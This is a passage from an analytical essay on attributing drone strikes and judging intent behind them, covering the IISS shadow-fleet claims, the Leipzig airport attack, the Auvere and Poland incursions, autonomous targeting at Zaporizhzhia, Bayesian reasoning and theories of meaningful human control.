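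The same problem affects a much larger claim about drones over Europe. IISS's *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe* (July 2026) judges it "highly likely" that the Kremlin conducted a drone campaign between August 2024 and February 2026, and "likely" that Russian-linked ships launched and recovered the drones. Many of the ships belong to the "shadow fleet", vessels with obscure ownership that Russia uses to get around sanctions. The researchers collected 144 incidents, about 48 per cent of them at military installations. According to Small Wars Journal's *The Shadow Fleet's Sky War* (2026), they drew on press reports and a conflict database, tracked ships through their transponders and satellite radar, and interviewed European defence officials.

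Small Wars Journal overstates the result by describing it as 144 incidents "tied to Russian shadow vessels". IISS argues that misidentification, amateurs and isolated provocations cannot explain the whole pattern. As Il Foglio's *Putin's unconventional war against Europe* (2026) points out, IISS does not claim that Russia was behind every sighting, or even that every object was a drone.

Dronewatch, a group that investigates drone sightings, replied that the pattern consists mostly of coincidences, according to The Insider's *IISS report linking Russia’s “shadow fleet” to drones in Europe*. It said that nobody had obtained a control signal, wreckage or video connecting a particular drone to a particular ship, and that in some cases the suspected ship was more than 100 kilometres away. Investigators found that the "drone" over the British air base at Lakenheath in November 2024 was an American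 F-15 fighter, and one Belgian case turned out to be a police helicopter. Many witnesses described blinking lights, but the Orlan-10, a Russian reconnaissance drone that IISS mentions, flies without them.

Searches of the ships have not helped IISS's case either. European Pravda's *Russia steps up surveillance of European military and nuclear sites* (2026) reports that German and Belgian authorities searched the cargo ship Hav Dolphin several times and found nothing, but IISS kept its assessment. ACLED's *Russia’s shadow fleet presents a sustained hybrid war threat at sea* (2026) reports that French soldiers boarded another vessel, a tanker known as the Pushpa or Boracay, on suspicion of involvement in the flights over Denmark. ACLED, which records violent events around the world and supplied some of IISS's data, concedes that the large number of shadow-fleet ships near the incidents makes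 attribution difficult.

That concession matters for the statistics. Suppose a Russian-linked ship is within 100 kilometres of a certain coastal base on six nights out of ten anyway. Finding one there on the night of a sighting then raises the odds that a ship launched the drone by a factor of at most 1.7, which is not much if the odds were low. A better test would compare nights with and without sightings. If ships were nearby on nine in ten nights with sightings but only six in ten nights without, that would be evidence of a connection.

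Judges face a similar choice between assessing evidence piece by piece and assessing it all together. Jain describes a long dispute at the International Criminal Court over which method is right, and notes that proof beyond reasonable doubt is much easier to reach when the evidence is assessed together. IISS assesses the incidents together, while Dronewatch assesses them one by one. Many weak items can add up to a strong case if their errors are independent, but here they probably are not. After an airport closes, more people watch the sky and report more planes, stars and hobby drones. Removing the mistaken sightings would also change the pattern that IISS wants to explain.

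None of this rules out Russian drone flights over western Europe. *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that Dronewatch and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reviewed about 60 sightings in 11 countries from August to November 2025 and found confirmed Russian drones in four. All four were in Poland, Romania or Moldova, where NATO aircraft shot the drones down or investigators identified debris. Drones that observe a base and fly home leave no debris, so a count based on wreckage would probably miss successful spying. The published evidence seems too weak to support "likely" for the ships, and "highly likely" for the campaign as a whole depends on interviews that outsiders cannot check.

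### Leipzig, from the drone to the government

The investigation at Leipzig/Halle Airport has gone much further, largely because police had an intact drone on the first night. Late on 4 August 2026, airport workers noticed it hovering between two Ukrainian Antonov cargo aircraft, and one worker reportedly kicked it to the ground, according to Kurier's *Deutsche Bundesanwaltschaft wird nach Drohnenvorfall in Leipzig tätig* (2026). It carried a fist-sized package containing Semtex, a plastic explosive that armies and blasting companies use. The device apparently failed to explode only because the detonator did not work.

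Nobody has shown that this drone was autonomous, and its equipment suggests that it was not. Security sources told Belousova, Klaus and Schneider (*Drohnen-Vorfall in Leipzig*) that it had antennas for the 5G mobile network. An expert told them that a pilot could steer such a drone over the internet from a café in Leipzig or from abroad. Even a drone that isn't autonomous can therefore be flown without an operator nearby. Flying it this way may leave other leads, though, because a drone on a mobile network needs a SIM card, and the network may have kept records of its connections.

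Police also found a second antenna, mounted on a tree near the airport. DNA on the antenna matched DNA inside a tin that had held explosives, according to The Insider's *German investigators identify Russian and Belarusian suspects in Leipzig airport drone attack* (2026), which draws on reports by Süddeutsche Zeitung, NDR and WDR. Investigators found a man's name through databases in Lithuania and Finland that contained the same DNA profile. He had entered Germany on an Italian tourist visa that investigators believe the consulate in Minsk issued in April.

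Investigators regard a second man as the organiser. He flew to Berlin in late July, drove towards Leipzig in a rental car and left Germany two days before the attack. German security agencies believe he is a GRU officer and knew of his possible ties to the GRU when he arrived, but they did not put him under surveillance, according to The Insider's *Suspect in Leipzig airport sabotage reportedly linked to Russian military intelligence* (2026), which draws on investigative files obtained by the newspaper Welt am Sonntag.

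By early November the federal police had located a presumed launch site on a track between the villages of Rabutz and Beuditz, and more suspected equipment near an industrial estate. They were also looking for a third person, who had ridden an e-bike around these places between 31 July and 4 August, wearing a thick jacket and gloves despite it being midsummer. dpa-AFX's *Drohnenangriff in Leipzig* (2026) notes that the picture on the wanted notice was generated by AI. It illustrates a description, so anyone who mistakes it for a photograph will overestimate the evidence the police have.

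Some details still conflict. Prosecutors suspected early on that a second drone had collided with a DHL cargo plane near the airport that night. Investigators found a third on 14 August, west of the airport, along with about 50 grams of what they took to be a military explosive, according to Reuters' *German investigators find third drone, explosives after failed airport attack*. But Welt am Sonntag reported that the attackers had three drones and that two were wrecked at take-off, in which case neither of those two could have hit the plane. The plane may have hit something else, or the attackers may have had a fourth drone; federal police experts think there may have been more than three. Reports also disagree about the suspects' passports, possibly because some suspects have more than one nationality.

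The evidence that helped police identify people came almost entirely from the preparations. If the attackers had used a fully autonomous drone, they would not have needed 5G antennas or, probably, the antenna on the tree, and the police would have had one DNA sample instead of two. The police would still have had the tin, the visa, the rental car, the launch site and the rider on the e-bike. Autonomy would have made the inquiry harder without making the attackers untraceable. On a battlefield, where a crew launches from its own side of the front, investigators could not collect this kind of evidence unless the crew's army let them in.

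Investigators relied on different evidence to connect the suspects to the Russian state. On 1 September, Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, announced that police work, patterns in the attack and intelligence findings together showed that Russia was responsible (Höller, 2026, *German government blames Russia for Leipzig airport drone attack with explosives*). He described the perpetrators as "low-level agents" working on behalf of Russian state authorities, but would not explain how investigators had connected them to Russian intelligence. The DNA supports the claim that a certain man handled the tin and the antenna, but the claim that Moscow sent him depends on material the public has not seen.

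### False claims, denials and planted evidence

A group may falsely claim an attack to get the credit or to help an ally avoid blame. At Abqaiq, investigators could check the Houthis' claim against the number and type of weapons, their direction and their range. Investigators also often withhold details that the real sender would know, such as the launch time, the route or a mark inside the airframe, to test claims. If the weapon was autonomous, the sender could also hand over the mission file for examiners to compare with the one in the wreckage.

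False denials are harder to test because the sender need not give any useful information. Deniability requires only enough doubt to make other governments hesitate, or to let friendly ones ignore the attack, even if they suspect the sender. In a passage reproduced in The Independent's *Russia is firing warning shots off the Isle of Wight* (2026), ACLED's report complains that when investigators of incidents at sea cannot prove intent or name a culprit, they close the case, nobody faces consequences and the incidents continue. But deniability did not protect Russia from consequences over Leipzig. Germany announced, without waiting for a conviction, that it would close the Russian consulate general in Bonn and the Russian House, a cultural centre in Berlin.

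Planted evidence is a bigger problem with wreckage than with most other finds. Armies regularly recover each other's drones in working order and could relaunch them, so the model alone does not prove who sent one. A builder can also fit parts from a rival's usual supplier or leave files in a foreign language on the memory card. Investigators can consider what a forger would have had to know and obtain. A false serial number takes a few minutes to write, but faking consistent wiring habits, explosives, and travel and phone records held by several companies and countries would take a large operation with many chances of a mistake.

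Vladimir Putin accused the German government of falsifying evidence over Leipzig to distract from its domestic troubles, and the Russian ambassador called the affair a "hastily concocted provocation". To forge the evidence, someone would have had to put the DNA of a man with police records in Finland and Lithuania inside a tin and on a tree, and the man would also have had to travel to Germany at about the right time. This is possible but far-fetched. The accusation is harder to rebut for the intelligence findings, because Germany has not published them.

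Another innocent explanation is that the suspects worked for somebody else, or that a GRU officer acted without orders. Bluewin's *Drone Carrying Explosives at Leipzig/Halle Airport* quotes the Russia expert Matthias Uhl, who saw signs of Russian intelligence but said that close surveillance of its agents in the West would have made the operation difficult. His objection is much weaker now that a suspected officer has reportedly passed through Berlin's airport unwatched. Hired helpers remain a weak point in any such case because they may not know who is paying them.

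### What governments know and what they publish

Tracing may stop because the evidence does not exist, or because a government has evidence that it will not show. Copenhagen seems to belong to the first kind. The police cannot establish that there was a drone, so they are unlikely to be hiding who operated it. Outsiders cannot rule out that an intelligence service knows more, and that Denmark prefers to leave the question open rather than confront Russia. But Denmark's leaders had already spoken of hybrid attacks, and its armed forces had just reported drones over their own bases. A government that wanted to avoid the subject would probably have kept that report quiet.

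Leipzig is better evidence for the other view. By 7 August, three days after the attack, American officials had told the Wall Street Journal that the drones likely belonged to Moscow. Germany named Russia more than three weeks later and kept its main grounds secret. After an ammunition depot in the Czech Republic exploded in 2014, the Czech government did not blame the GRU until 2021. Some of that delay may have been ordinary detective work, so a late accusation does not prove that a government knew early who was responsible.

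Jain reports a growing view among researchers that attribution is partly a political process. Its result depends on who is doing it, why, by when and to what standard of proof. A foreign minister may close a consulate on a strong probability, but a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, which people who quantify it usually put at 90 to 95 per cent. So Germany could have been right to act against Russia in September without having enough evidence to convict the man with the rental car.

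Governments also have decent reasons for secrecy. If Germany published an intercepted call, the GRU would learn which phone was unsafe. But a government can use the same argument to cover a weak case, and an outsider who hears only the conclusion cannot tell whether the secrecy is justified. It helps if the government gives its evidence to allies willing to disagree, or to a court or parliamentary committee that can examine it privately. The support that NATO and the European Union gave Germany is some reassurance, though allies also support each other out of loyalty.

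Technical limits seem to matter most early in a case, when investigators are trying to establish what flew and where it came from, and secrecy when they try to show who gave the order. An autonomous weapon makes the technical work harder because it sends no control signal that a receiver could locate. It may also make outsiders more dependent on secret evidence, since intercepted conversations or informants may be the only way to learn who ordered a launch. A trial in the Leipzig case would force prosecutors to reveal more of their evidence, but investigators reportedly doubt that they will ever get the suspects into court.

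## Telling an intended strike from an unintended one

Investigators may know who sent a weapon but not whether it hit the intended target. They can also form a view about intention without finding the sender, as they did after a drone struck a power plant in Estonia in March 2026. An autonomous weapon's software may pick the wrong object even when the launch and route go as planned and the engine works.

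### Five explanations for one strike

A drone may hit a power plant because the people who sent it planned that attack. They may instead have sent it after something else, and the software matched the wrong object. An engine or a rudder may have failed. Someone may have pushed the drone off course by jamming its satellite navigation or by "spoofing" it with false position signals. The senders may also have been probing the other country's defences, to see which radars switch on and how quickly fighters take off. In that case they wanted the drone to cross the border and may not have cared where it came down. Some of these explanations can be true together, since a jammed drone with recognition software could drift across a border and attack the first thing that fits its target profile.

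The programmed route is usually the most useful evidence, if the drone's memory survives. An examiner can compare the stored waypoints with the track that radar recorded. If the last waypoint is the power plant, someone planned the attack. If the waypoints lead to a port across the border but the track leaves that route halfway, jamming, spoofing or a fault is more likely. If the drone was spoofed, its own log may show it on course while radar shows it many kilometres away. Spoofing also tends to affect several drones in the same area, whereas a broken rudder affects only one. A probing flight could have waypoints inside the foreign country but no target at the end.

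The target profile helps distinguish a planned attack from a wrong match. If the profile lists only ships and the drone hit a chimney, the software probably made a mistake. If the profile lists chimneys, the software worked, but the senders may have meant the drone to find chimneys in another country.

Whether a drone carries a warhead is limited evidence of whether its senders meant it to reach the place it hit. An unarmed drone was not meant to blow anything up, but it may have been sent as a probe, or it may be a stray decoy, since armies fly unarmed decoys alongside armed drones to draw fire. Finding explosives rules out even less, because an attack drone that has lost its way still carries them.

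Investigators also look at what else was flying that night. If dozens of drones were attacking a nearby port, one of them could have strayed. In September 2026, Lithuanian officials also took into account how neighbouring countries reacted. According to Daily Baltic's *NKVC says Varėna object likely was not Ukrainian drone* (2026), Vilmantas Vitkauskas, who heads the national crisis centre, reasoned that a Ukrainian drone would have had to cross Belarus, which would probably have reported it. Because Belarus and Russia had barely reacted, he thought the object was probably something else, and officials considered whether it was a provocation or a test of Lithuania's response. His inference depends on Belarus reliably reporting such drones. The army recorded a second object that day, which turned out to be a flock of birds.

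### The strike at Auvere

At 3:43 a.m. on 25 March 2026, a drone flew out of Russian airspace and exploded against the smokestack of the Auvere power plant in north-eastern Estonia. The smokestack was damaged, but nobody was hurt and the electricity system kept running. Valga Municipality's *A lost drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant* quotes the prosecutor general, Astrid Asi, as saying that day, "According to current information, the drone was not aimed at Estonia." Investigators had not yet identified the drone.

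She probably relied on the other drones in the air at the time. Ukraine was attacking the Russian port of Ust-Luga, less than 50 kilometres from Auvere, with waves of drones. ERR News' *EDF commander* reports that Lieutenant General Andrus Merilo, commander of the Estonian Defence Forces, thought Russian electronic warfare had pushed some of them into Estonia. Another drone from the same wave came down in south-eastern Latvia. Merilo was fairly confident that the one at Auvere carried explosives and was either an attack drone or a decoy. A week later an adviser at the Estonian defence ministry said the drones had either strayed or been diverted, and mentioned Russian jamming and spoofing, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia names those responsible for drone incident and refutes Russia’s propaganda* (2026).

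Prosecutors closed the case in October. ERR News' *Investigation finds no deliberate activity aimed against Estonia in Auvere drone incident* quotes State Prosecutor Gardi Anderson as saying that too little of the drone survived the collision and explosion to establish its origin. Investigators consulted Ukrainian experts and commissioned a forensic examination to test whether it was a stray Ukrainian drone, but could not confirm that it was. Estonia's Internal Security Service nevertheless said that nothing it had gathered pointed to a deliberate act against Estonia. ERR's *Uurimine ei tuvastanud Auvere droonijuhtumis tahtlikku tegevust Eesti vastu* adds that investigators had no reason to think the drone was meant to damage the plant.

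An analyst can reach a view on whether a strike was intended without knowing who sent the drone. If the drone was Ukrainian, it almost certainly strayed, because Ukraine had no reason to bomb a country that supports it, but if it was Russian, someone may have aimed it at the plant. An analyst who thought there was a one in five chance that the drone was Russian, and a one in four chance that someone would have aimed a Russian drone at the plant, would put the chance of a deliberate attack at 5 per cent.

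Still, finding no sign of a plan is weaker evidence than finding signs of an accident. The explosion destroyed the parts that would have held a programmed route, so investigators would probably have found no route whether or not someone had entered one. The case for an accident therefore depends on the raid at Ust-Luga and the jamming, both of which officials knew about on the first morning. Even finding Ukrainian parts would not have settled the question entirely. Fakti.bg's *Poland drops case of drones with Polish SIM cards* reports a warning from Poland's defence minister that Russia holds captured Ukrainian drones and could use them for provocations.

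Estonian investigators had more evidence after a drone crashed in a field in Tartu County in August 2025. ERR News' *Crashed drone in Tartu County* reports that they found it was of Ukrainian origin, with traces of the explosives that attack drones carry, and that it had probably flown in a straight line from Russia through Latvia. A drone that has lost its navigation may fly straight because it holds its last heading, but a drone flying to a programmed point may do the same. The field is better evidence that the strike was unintended, since it contained nothing worth attacking. Ukraine had also attacked Ust-Luga, in Russia, a few days earlier. The investigators concluded that Estonia was not the target, but they could not identify who was responsible without legal help from Russia.

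### Putting numbers on the evidence

A hit on a power plant suggests a plan, while a raid next door suggests a stray. Bayes' rule is a formula for combining such clues. It starts from the odds of an explanation before the new evidence and multiplies them by a ratio, which is how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, divided by how likely it would be if the rival were true:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if deliberate) / P(evidence if drift)

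In a hypothetical case, a drone has crossed a border near a war. The investigator considers only two explanations, and first gives a deliberate attack a probability of 10 per cent and drift 90 per cent. She then learns that the drone hit a power plant. She thinks a deliberate attacker would choose a power plant 50 per cent of the time, but a drifting drone would hit one only 2 per cent of the time, because most of the country is forest and fields.

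Out of 1,000 such drones, attackers aimed 100, and 50 of those hit power plants. The other 900 drifted, and 18 of those hit power plants. So 50 of the 68 drones that hit power plants, or about 74 per cent, were aimed. The investigator first thought an attack unlikely and now thinks it probable.

Then she learns that there was heavy drone traffic nearby that night. She estimates that this would be true of one in ten deliberate attacks, since an attacker could choose any night, but of nine in ten drifting drones, since stray drones usually come from nearby traffic. That leaves 5 of the 50 deliberate hits and 16.2 of the 18 accidental ones, so the chance of a deliberate attack falls to 5 in 21.2, or about 24 per cent. In odds, she started at 1 to 9 for a deliberate attack, multiplied by 25 for the power plant and divided by 9 for the traffic. She would have reached the same answer in the other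 order.

The result depends on her starting estimate. An analyst who thought deliberate attacks made up 30 per cent of such cases would reach about 54 per cent on the same evidence, and one who started at 1 per cent would end below 3 per cent. She has also left out wrong matches and probing, which a real investigation would have to include.

The calculation also makes a less obvious assumption of independence, which is that once we know whether the drone was drifting or aimed, the traffic has no bearing on whether it hits a power plant. That could easily be false. Suppose the traffic was a raid on an oil port by drones whose software looked for tanks and chimneys. A stray from that raid might hit a power plant ten times in a hundred instead of twice, and the chance that the strike was deliberate would fall to about 6 per cent. An error in the estimate for the traffic could raise that chance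 instead. A clever attacker might wait for a busy night so that everyone would blame a stray, and if six in ten deliberate attackers did so, the answer would rise to about 65 per cent. Nobody has good data on how often attackers use a neighbour's raid as cover, so an honest investigator would report a range and explain which guess it depends on.

### The drones that entered Poland

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, while Russia was bombarding Ukraine, around 20 drones flew into Poland. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three. The Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* reports that Polish officials and several news organisations identified debris as Russian, probably from Gerbera drones. Russia denied targeting Poland, but Western governments disagreed mainly about whether the incursion was intentional. Wiener reports in *Poland rebuffs Trump, saying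 Russian drone incident wasn’t a mistake* that Donald Trump said "it could have been a mistake". Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that it wasn't, "and we know it". NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said the alliance was still assessing the incident.

The Russian defence ministry said that it had designated no targets for destruction in Poland and that the drones lacked the range to get there, according to OSW's *Weaken, divide and deter* (2025). The statement about targets could be true even if Russia sent the drones on purpose, because a probing flight needs no target. The argument about range is weak. Demagog's *Foreign drones over Poland. Where did they come from and why?* cites a Polish defence editor who puts the Gerbera's normal range at about 600 kilometres and says that extra fuel can extend it considerably. Clingendael's *A calculated move* (2025) reports that photographs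 of the wreckage showed that many of the drones carried additional fuel tanks in place of explosives. Demagog also reports that some had taken off from Belarus, which borders Poland.

Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, gave the most specific argument that the incursion was deliberate. Polskie Radio (2025) reports him as saying that 21 drones arrived over seven hours, all unarmed and all from a single launch site. He argued that strays from that night's attack on Ukraine would have included the same mix of armed and unarmed drones as the attack itself. If half the drones in the attack were armed and each one strayed independently, the chance of 21 unarmed strays would be about one in two million. But decoys that take off together and meet the same jamming would probably stray together, so the real chance could be far higher.

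The fact Sikorski relied on may also be wrong. Lieutenant General Maciej Klisz said two months later that 23 drones had crossed the border and that several had carried explosives, including some that people had taken for decoys, according to UNITED24 Media's *Absolutely Real Threat* (2025). If Klisz is right, the drones over Poland were more like the mixed force over Ukraine than Sikorski thought. The cause of the damage on the ground is also disputed. UNITED24 Media attributes a wrecked roof in the village of Wyryki to a Russian drone, while the Arms Control Association thinks debris from a NATO interceptor missile probably caused it. If the missile did cause it, the roof is not evidence of what the Russians were aiming at.

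Euromaidan Press' *Russia programmed drones along previously used violation routes* reports that some analysts think the flight paths followed those of earlier violations too closely to be navigation errors. Belarus blamed jamming. The similar routes would be strong evidence against that if jamming pushed drones in random directions, but jammed drones would go astray along similar paths each time if Russia often launches along the same corridor and the jammers stay in the same places. Detailed tracks could help, because a jammed drone should leave its course near a jammer. NATO, Poland and Ukraine all have long-range radar that may have recorded those tracks.

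Polish prosecutors closed their investigation in October 2026 without identifying anyone responsible. They found that some of the drones carried Polish SIM cards, according to UNN's *In Poland, the investigation into the incursion of Russian drones* (2026). A sender who fits a Polish SIM card may expect the drone to fly where Polish networks reach. But Polish cards can also roam on Ukrainian networks, so they would be weaker evidence of intent to enter Poland if drones that fell in Ukraine that night carried them too. The prosecutors have classified most of the file.

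A deliberate flight into Poland seems more likely than a mass navigation error, mainly because so many drones arrived over so many hours, some of them straight from Belarus. The purpose is less clear. bne IntelliNews' *What were Russian drones doing in Poland?* reports that some Russian military bloggers thought it was a "stress test" of NATO's air defences. Washington Examiner (2025) reported that a US Marine general told lawmakers the incursion was probably intentional, and that if it wasn't, "there's some significant incompetence there". Russian planners may also have sent drones close to the border without aiming for Poland, knowing that jamming would push some across and not minding.

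### Some tank or this tank

The Zaporizhzhia strike is easier to interpret in one respect, because the evidence hardly fits drift or probing. The drones arrived in waves, according to Meduza, and local air defence officials said that Russia was aiming them at military recruitment centres as well as petrol stations. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, the New York Times report behind the conflicting summaries of the strike, Kramer (2026) writes that operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it chose its exact target itself. So somebody planned the attack, but the drone hit the wall of another building, presumably by accident.

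If the operators wanted to hit a propane tank at that station, which tank did they intend to hit? Perhaps none in particular. The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out in 1956 that "I want a sloop" can mean two things. There may be a certain boat in the harbour that the speaker wants, or the speaker may just want to stop being without a boat, so that any sloop would do. Intentions can differ in the same way:

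- There is a tank that the operators intended to destroy.
- The operators intended that there should be some tank that they destroyed.

People can intend to hit a tank without intending to hit a particular one. To find out which they intended, we can ask whether they would have counted a hit on a different tank as a failure. If a crew wanted to destroy the tank on the left because it supplied an army post, hitting the one on the right would have been a mistake. If hitting either tank would have satisfied the crew, their intention was general.

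A pilot usually starts with a general intention and ends with a particular one. For example, a pilot ordered to destroy a propane tank sees two and steers at one of them. When software picks the tank, nobody forms an intention to hit that particular tank. On Kramer's account, the operators intended to hit a particular station but had only a general intention about which object to hit.

This still leaves the three people who died. Castellanos-Jankiewicz is right that the operators did not choose Tetiana Bubynets or anyone else as a victim, but it does not follow that nobody intended to kill. A man who fires into a crowd has chosen no victim either, and he may well intend to kill somebody in it. The operators may have wanted people at the station to die, or they may have wanted only to burn fuel and foreseen that people could die. (Whether foresight is enough for a crime depends on the crime's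 mental element.)

The drone's code does not show why anyone wanted the tanks attacked. The people who set up these flights may have chosen propane tanks to deprive the city of fuel, to frighten drivers, or because tanks are easy for software to recognise. Kramer writes that it is unclear why the Russians chose such targets for their tests. The whole series of attacks on petrol stations might reveal more than this one. If crews usually struck when drivers were queuing, and rarely at night, when they could have burned the same fuel, that would suggest they wanted to hit people.

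### Landmines and artillery

One might object that none of this is new. A soldier who buries an anti-vehicle mine does not know which vehicle will drive over it, and a gun crew shelling a wood does not know who is in it. But we still readily say that the soldier meant to blow up a vehicle and the crew meant to kill whoever was there.

The objection is correct that the absence of a chosen victim cannot by itself show that nobody is to blame. Long before drones had cameras and processors, people could use a weapon with a general intention to harm but no particular victim in mind. Investigators can infer something about a mine's purpose from where it was laid. A mine across the only path to a village well suggests a different purpose from one along the fence of a barracks. A drone's search area and target profile can support the same sort of inference.

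A mine explodes under anything heavy enough, and the soldier who lays it knows that a bus is heavy enough. A recognition network has no such simple rule that a person could read, and a white van with rounded edges may score high enough for the drone to attack it. Operators who intend to hit propane tanks launch a weapon that attacks whatever the network classifies as propane tanks, and they may have little idea how much these two groups of objects differ. The difference could have been large in Zaporizhzhia. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert quoted by Kramer, said that the drone had been "trained in virtual reality", and a simulated petrol station may lack the reflections, dirt and parked vans of a real one.

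An artillery crew chooses where to fire, so an investigator who finds the coordinates can compare them with the crater and ask what the crew believed was there. When a drone has searched a neighbourhood before diving, the investigator can infer much less about intention from the point of impact. Kramer also reports the argument that such weapons are safer than shells, because a shell falls without any check on what it will hit. If that proves true, there would be fewer unintended deaths, but the people who launched the drone would still have had no intention about the particular object it found.

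### When governments have to judge a motive

The difference between aiming at something and aiming at a particular target has already mattered in a case between two states. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag in Kuwaiti waters. The United States blamed Iran and destroyed Iranian oil platforms three days later. In April 1988 an American frigate, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, struck a mine, and the United States attacked more platforms. It claimed self-defence, which a state may invoke in response to an "armed attack".

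The International Court of Justice rejected that defence in its Oil Platforms judgment of 2003. It found that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile. The judges then considered what would follow if Iran had. They noted that a missile launched from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at that tanker, but only programmed to hit "some target in Kuwaiti waters". They also saw no proof that Iran had laid the mine that damaged another tanker, the *Bridgeton*, with the specific intention of harming that ship or other American vessels. Even together, they concluded, these incidents did not seem to be an armed attack on the United States. (Iran still got no compensation, because the court found that the strikes had not breached the trade clause it relied on.)

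If a victim always had to prove that the attacker meant to hit it in particular, a state could release weapons that search for "any ship" and deny that it had attacked anyone. William Taft, then the US State Department's legal adviser, objected that international law contains no such requirement. The judgment does not clearly impose that requirement. The court had other reasons for its conclusion, including weak proof and the limited gravity of the incidents, and it left open whether mining a single warship could be enough. It is perhaps better to read the passage as a point about evidence. A state whose ship has been hit needs to show that the attack was against it, and a target profile that fits only its ships would help a great deal.

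Governments usually have to respond long before a court can examine anything. They may retaliate against a state that had no quarrel with them if they mistake a stray drone for an attack, and dismissing a real attack as a stray may lead the sender to try again with more drones. Some responses make sense whether or not the strike was intended. Rutte called the Polish incursion "dangerous and unacceptable" whatever the intention, and NATO strengthened its defences along the whole eastern flank without deciding whether Russia had meant it. On the morning of the Auvere strike, Merilo said that Estonian forces would not fire at drones if debris might land in Russia, because they wanted to avoid unintended escalation.

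Weapons that react within seconds could leave less room for such caution. Researchers distinguish accidental escalation, which starts with an event nobody intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which a government acts deliberately without realising how the other side will take it. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describe a wargame in which players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. They switched these systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, and the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers also warned that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

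Using autonomy as a signal makes a strike hard to interpret. If a ship set to a high level of autonomy opens fire, its opponent cannot easily tell whether the captain ordered the shot or only chose the setting an hour earlier. RAND's study was exploratory and had no matching game with only crewed forces in the same crisis, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from the autonomous systems and how much from the scenario or the players.

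Later researchers have used designs that better isolate causes. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 that randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) put more than 100 national security experts into a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and randomly varied how accurate an AI weapon was and how well its crew had been trained. It then compared the experts with language models playing the same roles, and found broad agreement overall but significant differences in particular actions. In the game in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), AI players ran two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. Both this game and the comparison with language models are about who makes the decisions, and neither shows how a human leader would interpret a strike by an autonomous weapon.

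Erik Lin-Greenberg's experimental wargames, published in 2022, come closer. Players whose side lost a drone retaliated less than players who lost a crewed aircraft. This suggests that leaders treat uncrewed weapons differently, though probably because no pilot had died. The players also knew whether the other side had meant to shoot. A more direct test would give every group of players the same deadly strike, tell half of the groups that a pilot had chosen the target and the other half that software had, and compare their responses.

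## Finding out who was in control

When software picks the target, there may be nobody controlling the weapon when it attacks. People may still have controlled much of what it did by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target, or by keeping a way to call it back. An investigator who only asks "who was in control?" will probably get a vague answer, or the name of whoever was nearest. It is more useful to ask who could foresee the result, who set the weapon's limits, who could have stopped it and who understood how it worked. These may be four different people, and for some questions the answer may be nobody.

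### Four questions an investigator can answer

What people could foresee depends on the information they had before the launch. An officer with an aerial photograph of a petrol station and the flats beside it could foresee that a miss might kill residents. With only a map reference, the officer could not have foreseen this, but could have asked for a photograph.

The mission file should show where the weapon could search, for how long and what it could attack. The investigator also needs to know who could change each setting. If the developer set the match threshold at the factory and the crew could not adjust it, the crew did not control the threshold, even though they launched the weapon.

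Whether someone could have stopped the weapon depends partly on timing. Suppose the software selects a bus four seconds before impact. The picture takes one second to reach the operator, who needs two seconds to recognise the bus and press "abort", and the command takes another half a second to reach the weapon. That leaves the weapon half a second to turn away, or about 14 metres of flight at 100 km/h. The operator could hardly have cancelled the attack in that time, even if, according to the manual, operators can cancel any attack.

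Investigators often find it hardest to establish who understood the weapon, because several companies may each understand a part of it. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law sells a target-lock module that attaches to other manufacturers' drones, according to Hindustan Times. One firm may know how the module fails and another how the aircraft handles, while neither knows how the two behave together. The software can also change faster than people can study it. An American uncrewed jet, the YFQ-44A, has switched between two companies' autonomy software mid-flight. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months and replace it before anyone has fully reviewed the old version. An investigator therefore has to find out which version flew before asking who understood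 it.

At Zaporizhzhia, whoever chose a petrol station close to an apartment building could foresee that people might die. Whoever loaded the destination and the object classes set the drone's limits. If the examiners are right that the drone had no link, nobody could stop it after launch. The engineers presumably knew what kind of pictures they had trained the software on, but no public evidence shows that the crew knew.

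Other lists of what control requires are similar. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, for example, ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to intervene in time, and accountability. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* objects that they do not specify how much of each is enough.

### Responding to reasons and leading back to a person

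Moyes also coined the phrase "meaningful human control", though the UN experts now prefer "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Five years after Moyes introduced his phrase, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) complained in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that policymakers and designers still had no detailed theory of what it meant, and proposed one.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action only if the process that led to it can respond to good reasons and is their own. A man with a severe phobia of going out may be unable to leave the house to help someone in the street, even though he accepts that he ought to. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat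 a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and apply both requirements to it.

The weapon must respond to the relevant human reasons, a condition called "tracking". If a commander would call off an attack because children were at the target, the system has to behave differently when children are there. One right answer is not enough, because the system would also have to be right in circumstances that did not arise. For example, one neural network told photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well on the pictures it received, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

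Examiners can test for this if the software survives. They can show it a petrol station with and without people beside the tanks, or put a white van where a tank was, and see whether it still attacks. If the engineers at Zaporizhzhia trained the software to recognise only tanks, pumps and similar objects, it would have attacked the same way however many people were there.

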